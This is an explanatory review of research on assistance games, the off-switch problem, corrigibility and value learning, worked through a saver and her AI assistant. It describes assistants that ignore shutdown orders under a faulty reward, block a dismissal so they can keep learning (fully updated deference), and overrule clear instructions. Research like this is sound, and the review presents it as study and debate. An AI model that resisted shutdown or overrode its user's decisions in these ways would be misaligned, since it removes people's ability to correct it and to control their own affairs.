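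The best plan also depends on what the assistant and the person can tell each other. If the assistant can tell a saver everything it has observed, always waiting for her decision is among the best plans, while never waiting is among the best if she can tell the assistant everything she has observed. If they can talk at length in both directions, talking doesn't reduce the reward, and she never errs, the two plans earn the same reward, so the model gives no reason to prefer either.

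### How much doubt should the assistant have?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistant is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it more doubtful than that causes it to defer when it should act. Suppose the evidence warrants 95 percent confidence but the designer has fixed the assistant's confidence at 60 percent. It will then defer to someone who errs 20 percent of the time, and she will average 7.5 instead of the 9 she would get if it acted. In the researchers' simulations, the loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

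Too little doubt causes the opposite problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines where the assistant's uncertainty comes from. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player responds. Here the person sends the assistant a set of choices between pairs of options, such as two risottos, one with more butter. The assistant fits a statistical model to these choices, then decides whether to carry out a new proposal, defer to the person or leave things as they are.

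The results match those of the original game. Deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the assistant is uncertain, and never optimal if she makes errors and the assistant is certain. If she makes errors and the assistant is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the model's parameter values.

Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy choices, and compared four ways of learning from them. Three tracked how uncertain their estimates were and led to broadly similar decisions. The fourth kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred, which the proof had already implied. An assistant whose software cannot represent doubt can therefore have very little evidence about the person and still never ask her.

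Like asking a question, deferring is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs the trouble to the saver. When the assistant is 95 percent sure, letting a perfectly reliable saver check the order gains only 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues find that once messages carry a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. They advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise the assistant for communicating.

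They also consider a person with several aims that she cannot trade off against each other. She might want growth and security but have no view on how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Each choice then has two scores, and one choice beats another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. If she is rational, no alternative beats deferring. The assistant may still have no single best choice, because acting could score higher on growth and deferring higher on security.

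### When the assistant's model is wrong

Every result so far assumes that the assistant's probabilities are sound and that its reward function is correct apart from the unknown θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. Its examples concern corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

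In the first example, the assistant chooses between a safe path worth 1 to the person and a dangerous path worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely. At each step, the person recommends an action and the assistant decides whether to follow it. In 10 percent of cases, the reward function contains a sign error, so the assistant scores the dangerous path at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50 and takes it whatever she recommends. In half of these cases, or 5 percent overall, θ is 1 and she loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in the other cases, so no strategy of hers can raise her overall average above zero.

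Letting her order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty assistant values shutting down at 0 and continuing at either 2 or 54. Her order may change its belief about θ, but no value of θ in its model makes shutting down the better choice, so it treats the order as a mistake and continues. In the off-switch game, the assistant treats her veto as evidence, which can only shift its belief among possibilities that its model already contains.

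Carey compares this with an assistant hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can then recommend the safe path first and order a shutdown if the assistant ignores her, which earns her 0.9 on average. This protection disappears if the assistant can reach its goal by a route that gives her no chance to order a shutdown, because a faulty assistant will take that route.

A large reward for shutting down makes the assistant shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only equals what the assistant would have received by continuing, it is nearly indifferent between the two, so it will avoid the shutdown command for even a tiny gain. Carey would prefer to have a small module carry out shutdown commands, even when the rest of the system is faulty. The module would be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the assistant would have no incentive to remove it.

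Carey's worked examples all use a faulty reward function, but he adds that a wrong prior causes the same trouble. Suppose the designers in the savings example had given zero probability to the risky fund being worse for the saver. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the strength of each new piece of evidence, so it stays zero, and the assistant treats every refusal as a mistake. A merely overconfident prior does less damage. If the assistant starts out 99 percent sure that the fund is no worse for her, and assumes that she errs independently 10 percent of the time, its confidence would drop to 92 percent after one refusal, 55 percent after two and 12 percent after three. It would stop only at the third refusal, whereas an obedient assistant would have stopped at the first.

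### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game also assumes that the assistant can learn about u only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this important limitation. An assistant with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty for corrigibility.

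In an example from Arbital, an AI considers three reward functions equally likely. It starts to act on the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the first must be wrong. It could pick one of the other two and be right half the time, or pursue a compromise, which would score badly on both if they differ enough. Letting the programmers switch it off looks better, because they know which function is right and will pursue it, though perhaps less skillfully than the AI would.

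But the AI can also avoid shutdown, keep studying the programmers until it knows which reward function is right, and then pursue that one itself. If it is more skilled than they are, it prefers this to letting them take over.

The savings example shows when the further option is worth most. Suppose that she wants to dismiss the assistant for the coming year and choose the fund herself, and that whether the risky fund suits her will not change during the year. With e = 0.1, her own choices are worth 5 a month on average, or 60 over the year. If the assistant stayed and acted on its current guess, that would be worth only 24, so it should accept the dismissal if these were the only two options. But suppose it could also stay, leave the money in the safe fund for a month while it read her correspondence about the house, and then choose correctly for the other eleven months, which would be worth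 11 × 6 = 66. An assistant that maximises this reward would block the dismissal before it had learned anything, because it expects to learn later. If she never erred, her own choices would be worth 72, and it would accept the dismissal.

Giving the assistant doubts that no observation can resolve would not prevent this, as Arbital explains. The assistant defers only because it expects the person's behaviour to depend on what is good for her, which means it can learn what is good for her by watching her. If nothing she did could inform it, her veto would not either, and the assistant would act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

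Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a debate on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, so the assistant should propose it and wait for an answer unless it is already certain what the person will decide. This argument applies the original theorem to a new action, and it holds only if the person decides correctly. In the savings example, it protects a saver who never errs but not one who errs 10 percent of the time.

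Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects to gather useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. The AI can foresee that point and will protect itself now so that it can act later.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the AI would end up learning. Russell objected that the example works only because the AI rules out the true reward function from the start, which a sensible prior would never do. He argued that even if the prior excluded the true function, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit as long as it included one that was 0.1 percent different. Yudkowsky thought that any learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on something far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

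Some defenders of assistance games conclude that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. In the savings example, blocking the dismissal raises her reward from 60 to 66. If the assistant's model of her is right, she is better off by her own standards, and if the model is wrong, the fault lies in how the assistant learns what she values. These defenders see the objection as only restating what everyone already accepted, that designers need a correct way of learning values.

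Others answer that this is why the objection matters. They want a corrigible assistant because they doubt that anyone will get value learning right, and they hoped that uncertainty would be a safeguard if value learning failed. The argument shows that it is not, because the assistant's uncertainty comes from the same model that may be faulty. More data may not help either. An assistant with a wrong account of her mistakes can study her orders for decades and become steadily more confident of the wrong θ. People who give this answer can still value uncertainty as a stopgap while assistants have much left to learn and their best guesses are good enough to act on.

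In the mathematics, the assistant seems to consult the person only for information, and it stops when her answer would no longer change what it does. A commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concedes that uncertainty about the reward function makes a difference only while there is still information to gain. Some people accept this and think that an assistant that has learned enough should eventually stop deferring. Anyone who wants the person to keep control after that point has to give the assistant another reason to defer, such as a reward for her making the choice or a constraint on the assistant.

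In this model, her request, "from now on, you decide", is weak evidence about which fund suits her, but it does suggest that she finds being asked a nuisance. If the assistant is 60 percent sure and she errs 10 percent of the time, letting her veto each order is worth 3 points a month more than acting alone. The assistant should therefore keep proposing orders despite the request, unless each proposal causes her more than 3 points of trouble. If it were 95 percent sure, it would have stopped asking before she made the request. If she later said that she wanted to choose for herself again, this more confident assistant would hand back the decision only if it expected her to be wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

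## Is an instruction a command or evidence?

The off-switch game takes the assistant's uncertainty as given. In practice, an assistant learns much of what it knows about a person from her instructions, so it has to weigh each new instruction against what it learned from earlier ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an assistant that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about the person's reward function and then does whatever seems best for her.

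In their model, the person orders an action at each step, and the assistant then takes any action it chooses. As in an assistance game, only she knows θ. Each action has measurable features φ, such as a fund's average gain and average loss, and θ is now a list of weights, one for each feature:

reward of action a = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Her order depends only on the present state and on θ, so she is not trying to teach the assistant. For most of their results, Milli and colleagues also assume that the assistant's actions do not affect later steps. The assistant then has no reason to experiment and can choose the best action for the current step.

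They measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the assistant follows her order. The autonomy advantage, written Δ, is how much better she does on average than if it had followed the order:

Δ = E[ reward of the assistant's action − reward of the ordered action ]

An assistant that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

### Why only a perfect person gets perfect obedience

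The best assistant in this model averages the values of θ it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action that scores highest under that average. By Theorem 1, its advantage over obeying is never negative at any step. Obeying is always one of its options, so its best choice is at least as good on average.

Theorem 2 shows that if the assistant's estimate of θ converges on the true value, its advantage approaches the largest possible one, which is the gap between the reward from perfect orders and the reward from hers. The less reliable she is, the larger this gap is, and the more she eventually gains from the assistant's disobedience. Its obedience approaches the share of her orders that are the best available, because it eventually follows only those.

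According to Theorem 3, the best assistant always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, each order rules out every θ for which some other action would have been better. Her latest order is then best under every θ that remains, and so under their average. If she errs at some steady rate, and the assistant's prior gives the true θ some probability, the assistant will eventually learn θ well enough to recognise some of her mistakes, and it gains by not carrying them out. The theorem covers the whole series of orders, so the best assistant may well follow an unreliable person's first few.

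### Seven orders against four

Suppose the woman with the savings sends her assistant an order each month for either the safe fund (A) or the risky fund (B). In the assistant's model, the same fund is right for her every month, each fund is equally likely at the start to be the right one, and each of her orders has a 70 percent chance of being right. Seven of her first ten orders were for A, and today she orders B.

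Each order for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3, and each order for B divides them by the same amount. With seven orders for A and four for B, the odds are

(0.7/0.3)⁷⁻⁴ = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

The assistant is therefore 93 percent sure that A is right, and it buys A instead of following today's order. It would have overruled her even if A had led by only two orders before today.

If a right purchase is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an obedient assistant gets her an average of 0.7 a month. An assistant that infers the right fund gets close to 1 as orders accumulate, so its advantage approaches 0.3 and the share of orders it follows falls to 70 percent, as Theorem 2 predicts. If she were right only 60 percent of the time, the advantage would approach 0.4, but more slowly, because the same eleven orders would give odds of only 3.4 to 1.

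### The first order

An assistant that overruled a person's first order would be alarming, and Theorem 4 shows that how often this happens depends on the method of inference. Milli and colleagues compare the best assistant with one that uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing, without a prior, the θ that makes her orders so far most probable. After one order, this is a θ under which that order was the best action, if such a θ exists, so the assistant follows the order. (The size of θ is capped, because otherwise larger weights would keep making the order more probable and there would be no maximum.) No assistant that acts on an estimate of θ can follow more first orders.

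An assistant's prior can outweigh a single order. If the assistant starts out 90 percent sure that the safe fund is right and the person's first order is for the risky one, it is still 79 percent sure of the safe fund and overrules her. A maximum-likelihood assistant would buy the risky fund, but it is guaranteed to obey only the first order. By the eleventh order in the example above, maximum likelihood also selects A.

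Some orders are not best under any θ. Suppose she tells the assistant to leave this month's 200 dollars in her current account, which earns nothing. In the assistant's model, the safe fund gains a dollar and never loses, so it beats the current account whatever θ is. Every assistant that estimates θ will refuse this order, however often she repeats it. She may have a good reason, such as a car repair on Friday, but the model has no feature for needing cash.

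### When the model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues simulated the maximum-likelihood assistant with 10 actions and 10 features, drawing θ and the features at random. They set β to 2, which corresponds to 0.5 on the scale used for the earlier examples, because a higher β in their formula means a noisier person. When the assistant's model was correct, the results matched the theorems. The assistant earned more than an obedient one, and it obeyed less as it learned. With noisier simulated people, its advantage rose more slowly but ended higher.

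They then gave the assistant incorrect lists of features. When the list included extra features that didn't affect the reward, the assistant was more obedient than it would have been with the true list, but it still reached the full advantage in the end. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with an assistant that simply did as she said. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

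In the savings example, a missing feature can lead the assistant to overrule an order that suits her. Suppose she ordered the safe fund for most of last year because she was about to buy a house. Last week she gave up on the house, so the money can now stay invested for twenty years and the risky fund suits her better. The assistant's model has no feature for when she will need the money, so it treats all eleven months alike and counts today's order as one of her mistakes. If she orders the risky fund every month from now on, the assistant will overrule her for the first three months, have no preference in the fourth, and agree with her in the fifth.

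A general suspicion that circumstances might have changed would not help much. Today's order has its usual 70 percent chance of being right if something has changed, but only a 7 percent chance if nothing has. The assistant would have to be more than 68 percent sure of a change before following the order became the better choice. Telling it about the house would work far better than repeating the order, provided its model can represent that information.

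A wrong estimate of how reliable she is does less harm. By Theorem 5, it never changes what the maximum-likelihood assistant does, because it multiplies every weight in θ by the same number and so leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It can change what the best assistant does, because it alters how much her orders count relative to the prior. With even starting odds, that assistant would buy A today whether it believed she was right 60 or 90 percent of the time. With starting odds of 9 to 1 in favour of B, it would buy B if it believed she was right 60 percent of the time, but A if it believed 70 percent. This protection applies only to misjudging how noisy her orders are, not to consistent mistakes in them.

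They also propose a test for missing features. The assistant obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether a maximum-likelihood estimate based on each order alone would recommend the same action. If the features are complete, the estimate should nearly always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, a feature is probably missing, and the assistant goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this assistant did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The test would detect a missing feature if a saver kept asking for her money to stay in her current account. It would not catch the change in her house plans, because either fund is best under some θ, so each order can be explained on its own.

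### Objectives as evidence

People also tell assistants what to aim for, and they can get that wrong too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated objective as an observation about the true one, which the assistant should interpret in light of the situations its author had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write down a reward function if it produces good behaviour in those situations:

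P(stated objective | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces there)

Suppose the saver says, "always buy the fund with the highest average return." She has two funds in mind, both of which she can sell on any day. A year later, her bank adds a third with a higher return that locks money up for ten years. An assistant that takes the instruction literally buys the new fund. An assistant that uses inverse reward design works out which reward functions would have made the instruction a good one when there were only two funds. A reward function that ignores lock-ins and one that penalises them heavily both fit, because neither of the original funds had a lock-in, so the assistant should conclude that it doesn't know how she feels about them.

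But a robot that maximises expected reward will act on the average of the possible reward functions, however unsure it is which one is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their simulated robot sample plausible reward functions, score each route by its lowest reward under any of them, and choose the route with the highest score.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method on a grid of terrain. The designer wrote a reward function for a world of dirt, grass and targets, and the robot then had to cross a world that was 5 percent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. This was still true when the robot had no lava sensor and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did much worse when the designer's reward function relied on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could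 mistake lava for a target.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, as the researchers acknowledge. A savings assistant that worked this way might reject a new fund with unusually low fees just as it rejects the one with the lock-in. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. The method also fails if the prior excludes anything close to the true reward function, as in Carey's examples. One later extension, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets a designer write a separate objective for each situation and combines these objectives as independent evidence about one true reward function.

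### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this idea to almost anything a person does around an assistant. To interpret an action, a modeller specifies what else the person could have done and what each alternative would have meant for the assistant's actions. The noisily rational formula then gives the probability of the person's choice under each reward function. For the saver, this might look as follows.

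| What she does | What she could have done | What the assistant infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans | Picked the other | The chosen plan is probably better for her |
| Cancels an order halfway | Let it finish | Stopping there is better than finishing |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Plans that fit it tend to be better than plans that fit the others |
| States an objective | Stated another | It works well in the cases she had in mind |
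| Scolds the assistant | Praised it | It did worse than she expected |

The alternatives a person could have chosen add information to an instruction's literal meaning. Jeon and colleagues use the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. Standing still would comply, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have told it to. A person's choice between kinds of feedback is also informative. In one simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path near lava or switch the robot off. A robot that considered which option the person chose ruled out more reward functions than one that considered only the feedback itself.

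This approach lets an assistant combine all the evidence it sees. If the pieces are independent given the reward function, it multiplies their probabilities, as the savings assistant did with eleven orders. But the modeller also has to assume which alternatives a person had in mind, and that assumption can be wrong because nobody observes them. If the saver's app had listed the risky fund on a second page that she never opened, her seven orders for the safe fund would be weak evidence of how she feels about losses. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

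### Literal people and teaching people

The assistant may misjudge whether the person is trying to teach it. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a robot that expected signals drew a confident but wrong conclusion from someone who was not sending any. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to expect teaching from a person who is simply acting or to miss it when she is teaching.

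In their illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but is unsure whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a teaching person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers grass equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it becomes 67 percent sure that grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain.

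Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in the same order, whatever the task:

1. a teaching person with a robot that expects teaching;
2. a teaching person with a literal robot;
3. a literal person with a literal robot;
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching.

The first pairing is at least as good as the second because the robot that expects teaching is the best possible partner for a teaching person. The second is at least as good as the third because, by definition, teaching does not make a person worse off with a literal robot. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person. A literal robot paired with a teaching person therefore never does worse than a robot that expects teaching paired with a literal person.

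Milli and Dragan then used recordings of sixty people crossing a grid whose three colours of tile could each be safe or dangerous. In half the experiment, people were told just to score points. In the other half, they were told that a learner would study their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. As predicted, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with people who were only scoring points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot even did slightly, though not significantly, better with people who were trying to teach. One reason seems to be that people differ, as the literal model better described 30 percent of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed, but this explains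 only part of the gap in the real data.

### Finding out what an instruction means

In these experiments, a "literal" person is one who acts without trying to teach. This is different from taking someone's words literally, which often works badly. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that interprets ambiguous requests using what the speaker is doing. It assumes that she has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. For each possible goal, it computes such plans, uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to say those words given each plan, and combines this with the evidence from her movements. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

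In one puzzle, a player asks for a red key when there are three. The assistant brings the one that opens the way to the gem she is walking towards. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and the assistant brings both. When there are two red doors and she asks the assistant to unlock one, it unlocks the one that leads to both gems she might want.

Across 30 such puzzles, 97 percent of the help this assistant chose was right, compared with 58 and 65 percent for two versions that interpreted the words alone. Reaching the goal took about one and a half times as many steps with the literal versions. The assistant's choices also correlated at 0.96 with the average judgement of 100 human participants. The player was simulated, and her goal was always one of four gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that their assistant cannot yet ask what she meant, as people usually do when they are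 unsure.

This is good evidence for using context to work out what an instruction means, but not for overruling an instruction whose meaning is clear. The researchers counted help as right only if it was consistent with what the player had asked for. In the savings example, "buy the risky fund" is unambiguous, so the assistant that buys the safe fund understands her instruction and overrules it.

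### The case for commands that bind

Alternatively, a clear order could settle what the assistant may do, whatever it believes about her reward function. One argument for this is predictability. When orders are only evidence, the effect of today's order depends on all the earlier ones and on a model she can't see, so she can't tell in advance what the assistant will buy. Developers face a similar difficulty with AI agents because they have no clear way to mark which instructions an agent must follow and which are advice. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes agents that do simple arithmetic themselves despite instructions that require a calculator tool, which can look like good judgement if the answer is right. The paper suggests replacing a single long prompt with structured policies that separate requirements from advice.

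The money is hers, and many people would say this gives her the right to decide, regardless of how often she is wrong. Milli and colleagues' reward function does not represent this right. A modeller could add a reward for following her orders, but the assistant would then trade it off against returns, and a high enough return would still outweigh it.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) say they think machines should sometimes refuse an instruction, but that they must give reasons and the person should often be able to override them. She could override a refusal that protects only herself, or one based on ethics, social norms or the law, if she understands the violation and accepts liability for it. The exception is a refusal that protects other people, who have not agreed to the risk. On this view, the assistant could warn the saver that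 the risky fund looks wrong for her, but would have to buy the fund if she insisted. The paper is not entirely consistent about danger to the user, since it says earlier that a blind person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car.

The third argument is that obedience limits the damage from a wrong model. An obedient assistant gives up the autonomy advantage, which in the savings example is at most 0.3 a month, but her gains don't depend on whether anyone thought to include house purchases in its model. Milli and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theorems. They want assistants to eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but think assistants should err on the side of obedience until then.

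An objection to strict obedience is that people sometimes give dangerous orders. A strictly obedient assistant would have sent her savings to a fraudster if she had believed his story and told it to.

### A game of justified refusal

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model an assistant that obeys by default and refuses only to prevent harm, like a guide dog that will not step into traffic. A leader proposes an action, and the assistant obeys or refuses. If the assistant refuses, nothing changes and the leader can propose something else. Unlike the assistant in Milli and colleagues' model, this one cannot substitute its own action.

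Some actions reach the leader's goal at once, some harm her, and the rest do neither. She can recognise the ones that reach the goal but can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being harmed. The follower gets 1 for refusing a harmful action, −1 for refusing a harmless one and −1 for obeying a harmful one.

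In a game with a single step, the follower's best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and carry out any others the leader proposes. If an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys. The follower receives no reward when the leader reaches the goal and doesn't need to know why she wants it, so such an assistant would be easier to design.

When the task has more steps, this reward creates a problem. Hornig and Mirsky define a safety trap as a set of situations in which no harmless action leads to the goal or out of the set. Inside a trap, the leader keeps proposing actions and the follower earns a point each time it refuses a harmful one, so it would rather she were in a trap than at her goal. Hornig and Mirsky argue that she can avoid this by insisting on actions that lead to the goal, since the follower loses a point each time it refuses a harmless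 action, and that optimal play therefore reaches the goal whenever a safe route exists. Their brief argument seems to require her to know which actions lead towards the goal, although the model lets her recognise only those that reach it immediately.

In the savings example, whether the assistant obeys depends on what counts as harm. Hornig and Mirsky count an action as harmful if its value to the leader is below zero. Buying the risky fund is worth 4 to the saver if her θ is 1 and −4 if it is 2, so the assistant would have to infer θ before deciding whether to obey. A wrong model could again lead it to refuse a good order. If harm meant only things like paying a known fraudster or leaving her unable to pay the rent, the assistant would refuse those orders but buy the risky fund when she asked, without having to infer θ.

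An assistant can also prevent harm without refusing outright. The agents in *R-HTN* (2026) have standing directives, and when a command would violate one, they look for another way to achieve what the user intended, much as a guide dog waits for the traffic and then crosses. This is more helpful than refusing, but it again requires the assistant to infer the user's intent. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) suggests that an agent's departure from an instruction should be in proportion to its autonomy. An assistant with permission only to place orders might then refuse an order, but not substitute a different one.

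Hornig and Mirsky's results are theoretical and assume a world that stays the same and a follower that never errs. They point out that real systems make mistakes, which makes a safety trap especially dangerous because the leader may keep proposing harmful actions indefinitely. If the follower wrongly let through 1 percent of them, the leader would have a 63 percent chance of coming to harm within a hundred such proposals.

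## What if a person's preferences conflict over time?

An assistant can learn from a person's instructions only if, apart from errors, they all reflect one reward function. Suppose the saver tells her assistant in March, "if the market crashes, do not let me sell." When it crashes in October, she tells the assistant to sell. An assistant that obeys the latest order sells. An assistant like the one in Milli and colleagues' model treats both orders as noisy evidence about a single θ, so it has to regard one of them as a mistake, even though she may have meant both.

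### How the weight of later rewards changes

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away, relative to the same reward now. Three kinds are common:

- exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ, the rule in the earlier sections;
- hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a steeper fall;
- present-biased discounting, where a reward now has weight 1 and a reward t steps later has weight γᵗ/b, with b greater than 1.

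Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion, so two future rewards keep their ranking as they come closer. Hyperbolic discounting cuts the weight most for the first day of waiting, so the ranking can reverse. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but also prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, she switches to the 100. She is time-inconsistent because she abandons her plan without learning anything new.

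Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, as Skalse and Abate (2025) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They add that hyperbolic discounting describes people better, according to extensive behavioural research.

We can model the crash using present bias with b = 2 and γ = 1, so that everything later counts for half. Selling brings immediate relief worth 6 but leads to a loss of 10 later from missing the recovery. Holding is worth 0.

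| How she judges the sale | Relief | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In March, when both are in the future | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| On the day of the crash | 6 | −5 | +1 |
| With no bias at any time | 6 | −10 | −4 |

She wants to hold in March but to sell on the day, although her relief, losses and bias do not change.

Her response depends on whether she foresees the reversal. A naive planner assumes she will later weigh things as she does today. In March she expects to hold, so she sees no need for protection, and she later sells. A sophisticated planner predicts her own reversal. In March she would pay up to 2 for a lock that prevents the sale if she were certain of a crash, and up to 1 if she thought a crash had an even chance. Without a lock, she too will sell, because foreseeing the bias does not remove it.

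Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The resolute planner joins and exercises, the naive planner joins but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated planner never joins.

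### Whose request is it?

When she says "do not let me sell" in March, she sides with the self who is planning over the self who will be in the crash. Economists often describe such conflicts as being between a series of selves, each of whom controls one period. If the assistant refuses to sell, her October self will have a complaint, because she judges that the refusal leaves her worse off by 1.

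There is a good case for the March self. The relief from selling is real, but even at full weight it is smaller than the cost. Selling looks right to her only on the day itself, and once the relief has passed and only the cost remains, she will also wish she had held. But this argument assumes that the figures of 6 for the relief and 10 for the cost are correct, and that the bias lies in how she weighs them. If she instead misjudges in March, because she has forgotten how bad a crash feels, the relief might really be worth 12, and an unbiased total would favour selling. The assistant therefore has to use her biased behaviour to work out what she values apart from the bias.

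### Learning from someone who gives in

Evans and colleagues built a model for this purpose. It keeps the noisily rational formula, but computes the value of each action as the person herself would see it, discounting included:

value of a in state s at delay d = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[value of the next action at delay d + 1]

U is the undiscounted reward, and d is how far ahead a step is when she plans it. A naive planner predicts her next action assuming she will choose it with today's weights. A sophisticated planner predicts it with d reset to 0, which is how she will actually choose. From a series of actions, the model then infers a joint probability distribution over her rewards, beliefs about the world, steepness k, noisiness and type (naive or sophisticated).

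They tested the model on a person walking through a small town to find a meal. The town has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, and the shortest way to the cafe leads past one of the branches. One walker takes that route and ends up in the donut store. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the other branch, which was closer, and someone who simply wanted the cafe would have kept walking. Under the model, if the walker knows the town, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and prefers the cafe to donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

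Another walker takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donuts. She may be sophisticated, meaning that she expects to give in to temptation if she passes them. If she might not know the town, she may instead have been heading for the noodle shop without realising that it was closed. A saver may also plan around how she expects to behave. If she keeps her money in the safe fund because she expects to panic in the risky one, an assistant that ignores this possibility will conclude that she hates losses.

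In the hardest test, the same walker eats donuts on two outings and takes the detour to the cafe on one. A model without time-inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe.

They compared these conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants saw earlier outings that suggested a preference for the cafe, then rated several explanations of a new outing. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 participants saw a single outing without that background and wrote their own explanations. Mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, and the model's three most probable explanations matched the participants' top three. In the last experiment, 50 participants saw the three outings, and 54 percent of their judgements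 favoured the cafe.

That 54 percent has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. The model's 0.59 also depends on its starting assumptions, and rises if they make very noisy behaviour less likely. The experiments are better evidence that the model's inferences match those of human observers than that either set is correct, because the walker was fictional and had no actual preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a standard other than human guesses.

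### What behaviour cannot reveal

More observation may not settle the matter, even for an assistant that knows how the person discounts. Suppose it knows that the saver counts everything later at half. On the day, a sale with relief of 6 and a later cost of 10 scores +1 for her, and so does a sale with relief of 1.5 and a later cost of 1. At any level of noise she is equally likely to sell in both cases, so the assistant can't tell them apart however many crashes it observes. An unbiased person should hold in the first case, where selling scores −4 without the discount, and sell in the second, where it scores +0.5.

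Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They consider tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, and assume the observer sees the complete pattern of behaviour. In nearly all such tasks, every reward function has a counterpart that produces exactly the same biased behaviour but would lead someone who discounts exponentially to choose differently. The only exception is when biased and exponential discounting give the same relative weight to a reward one step away. The result holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated planners.

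Her request in March does help the assistant interpret the two sales. With the smaller figures, selling would have scored +0.25 in advance, so she would have had no reason to ask for protection. But if the assistant treats the request as one more action in a longer task, the theorem applies to that task too, and there will still be some other pair of reward functions that her behaviour cannot distinguish. Skalse and Abate conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour alone is not enough. Their proof does not cover an assistant that can ask her what the relief is worth to her.

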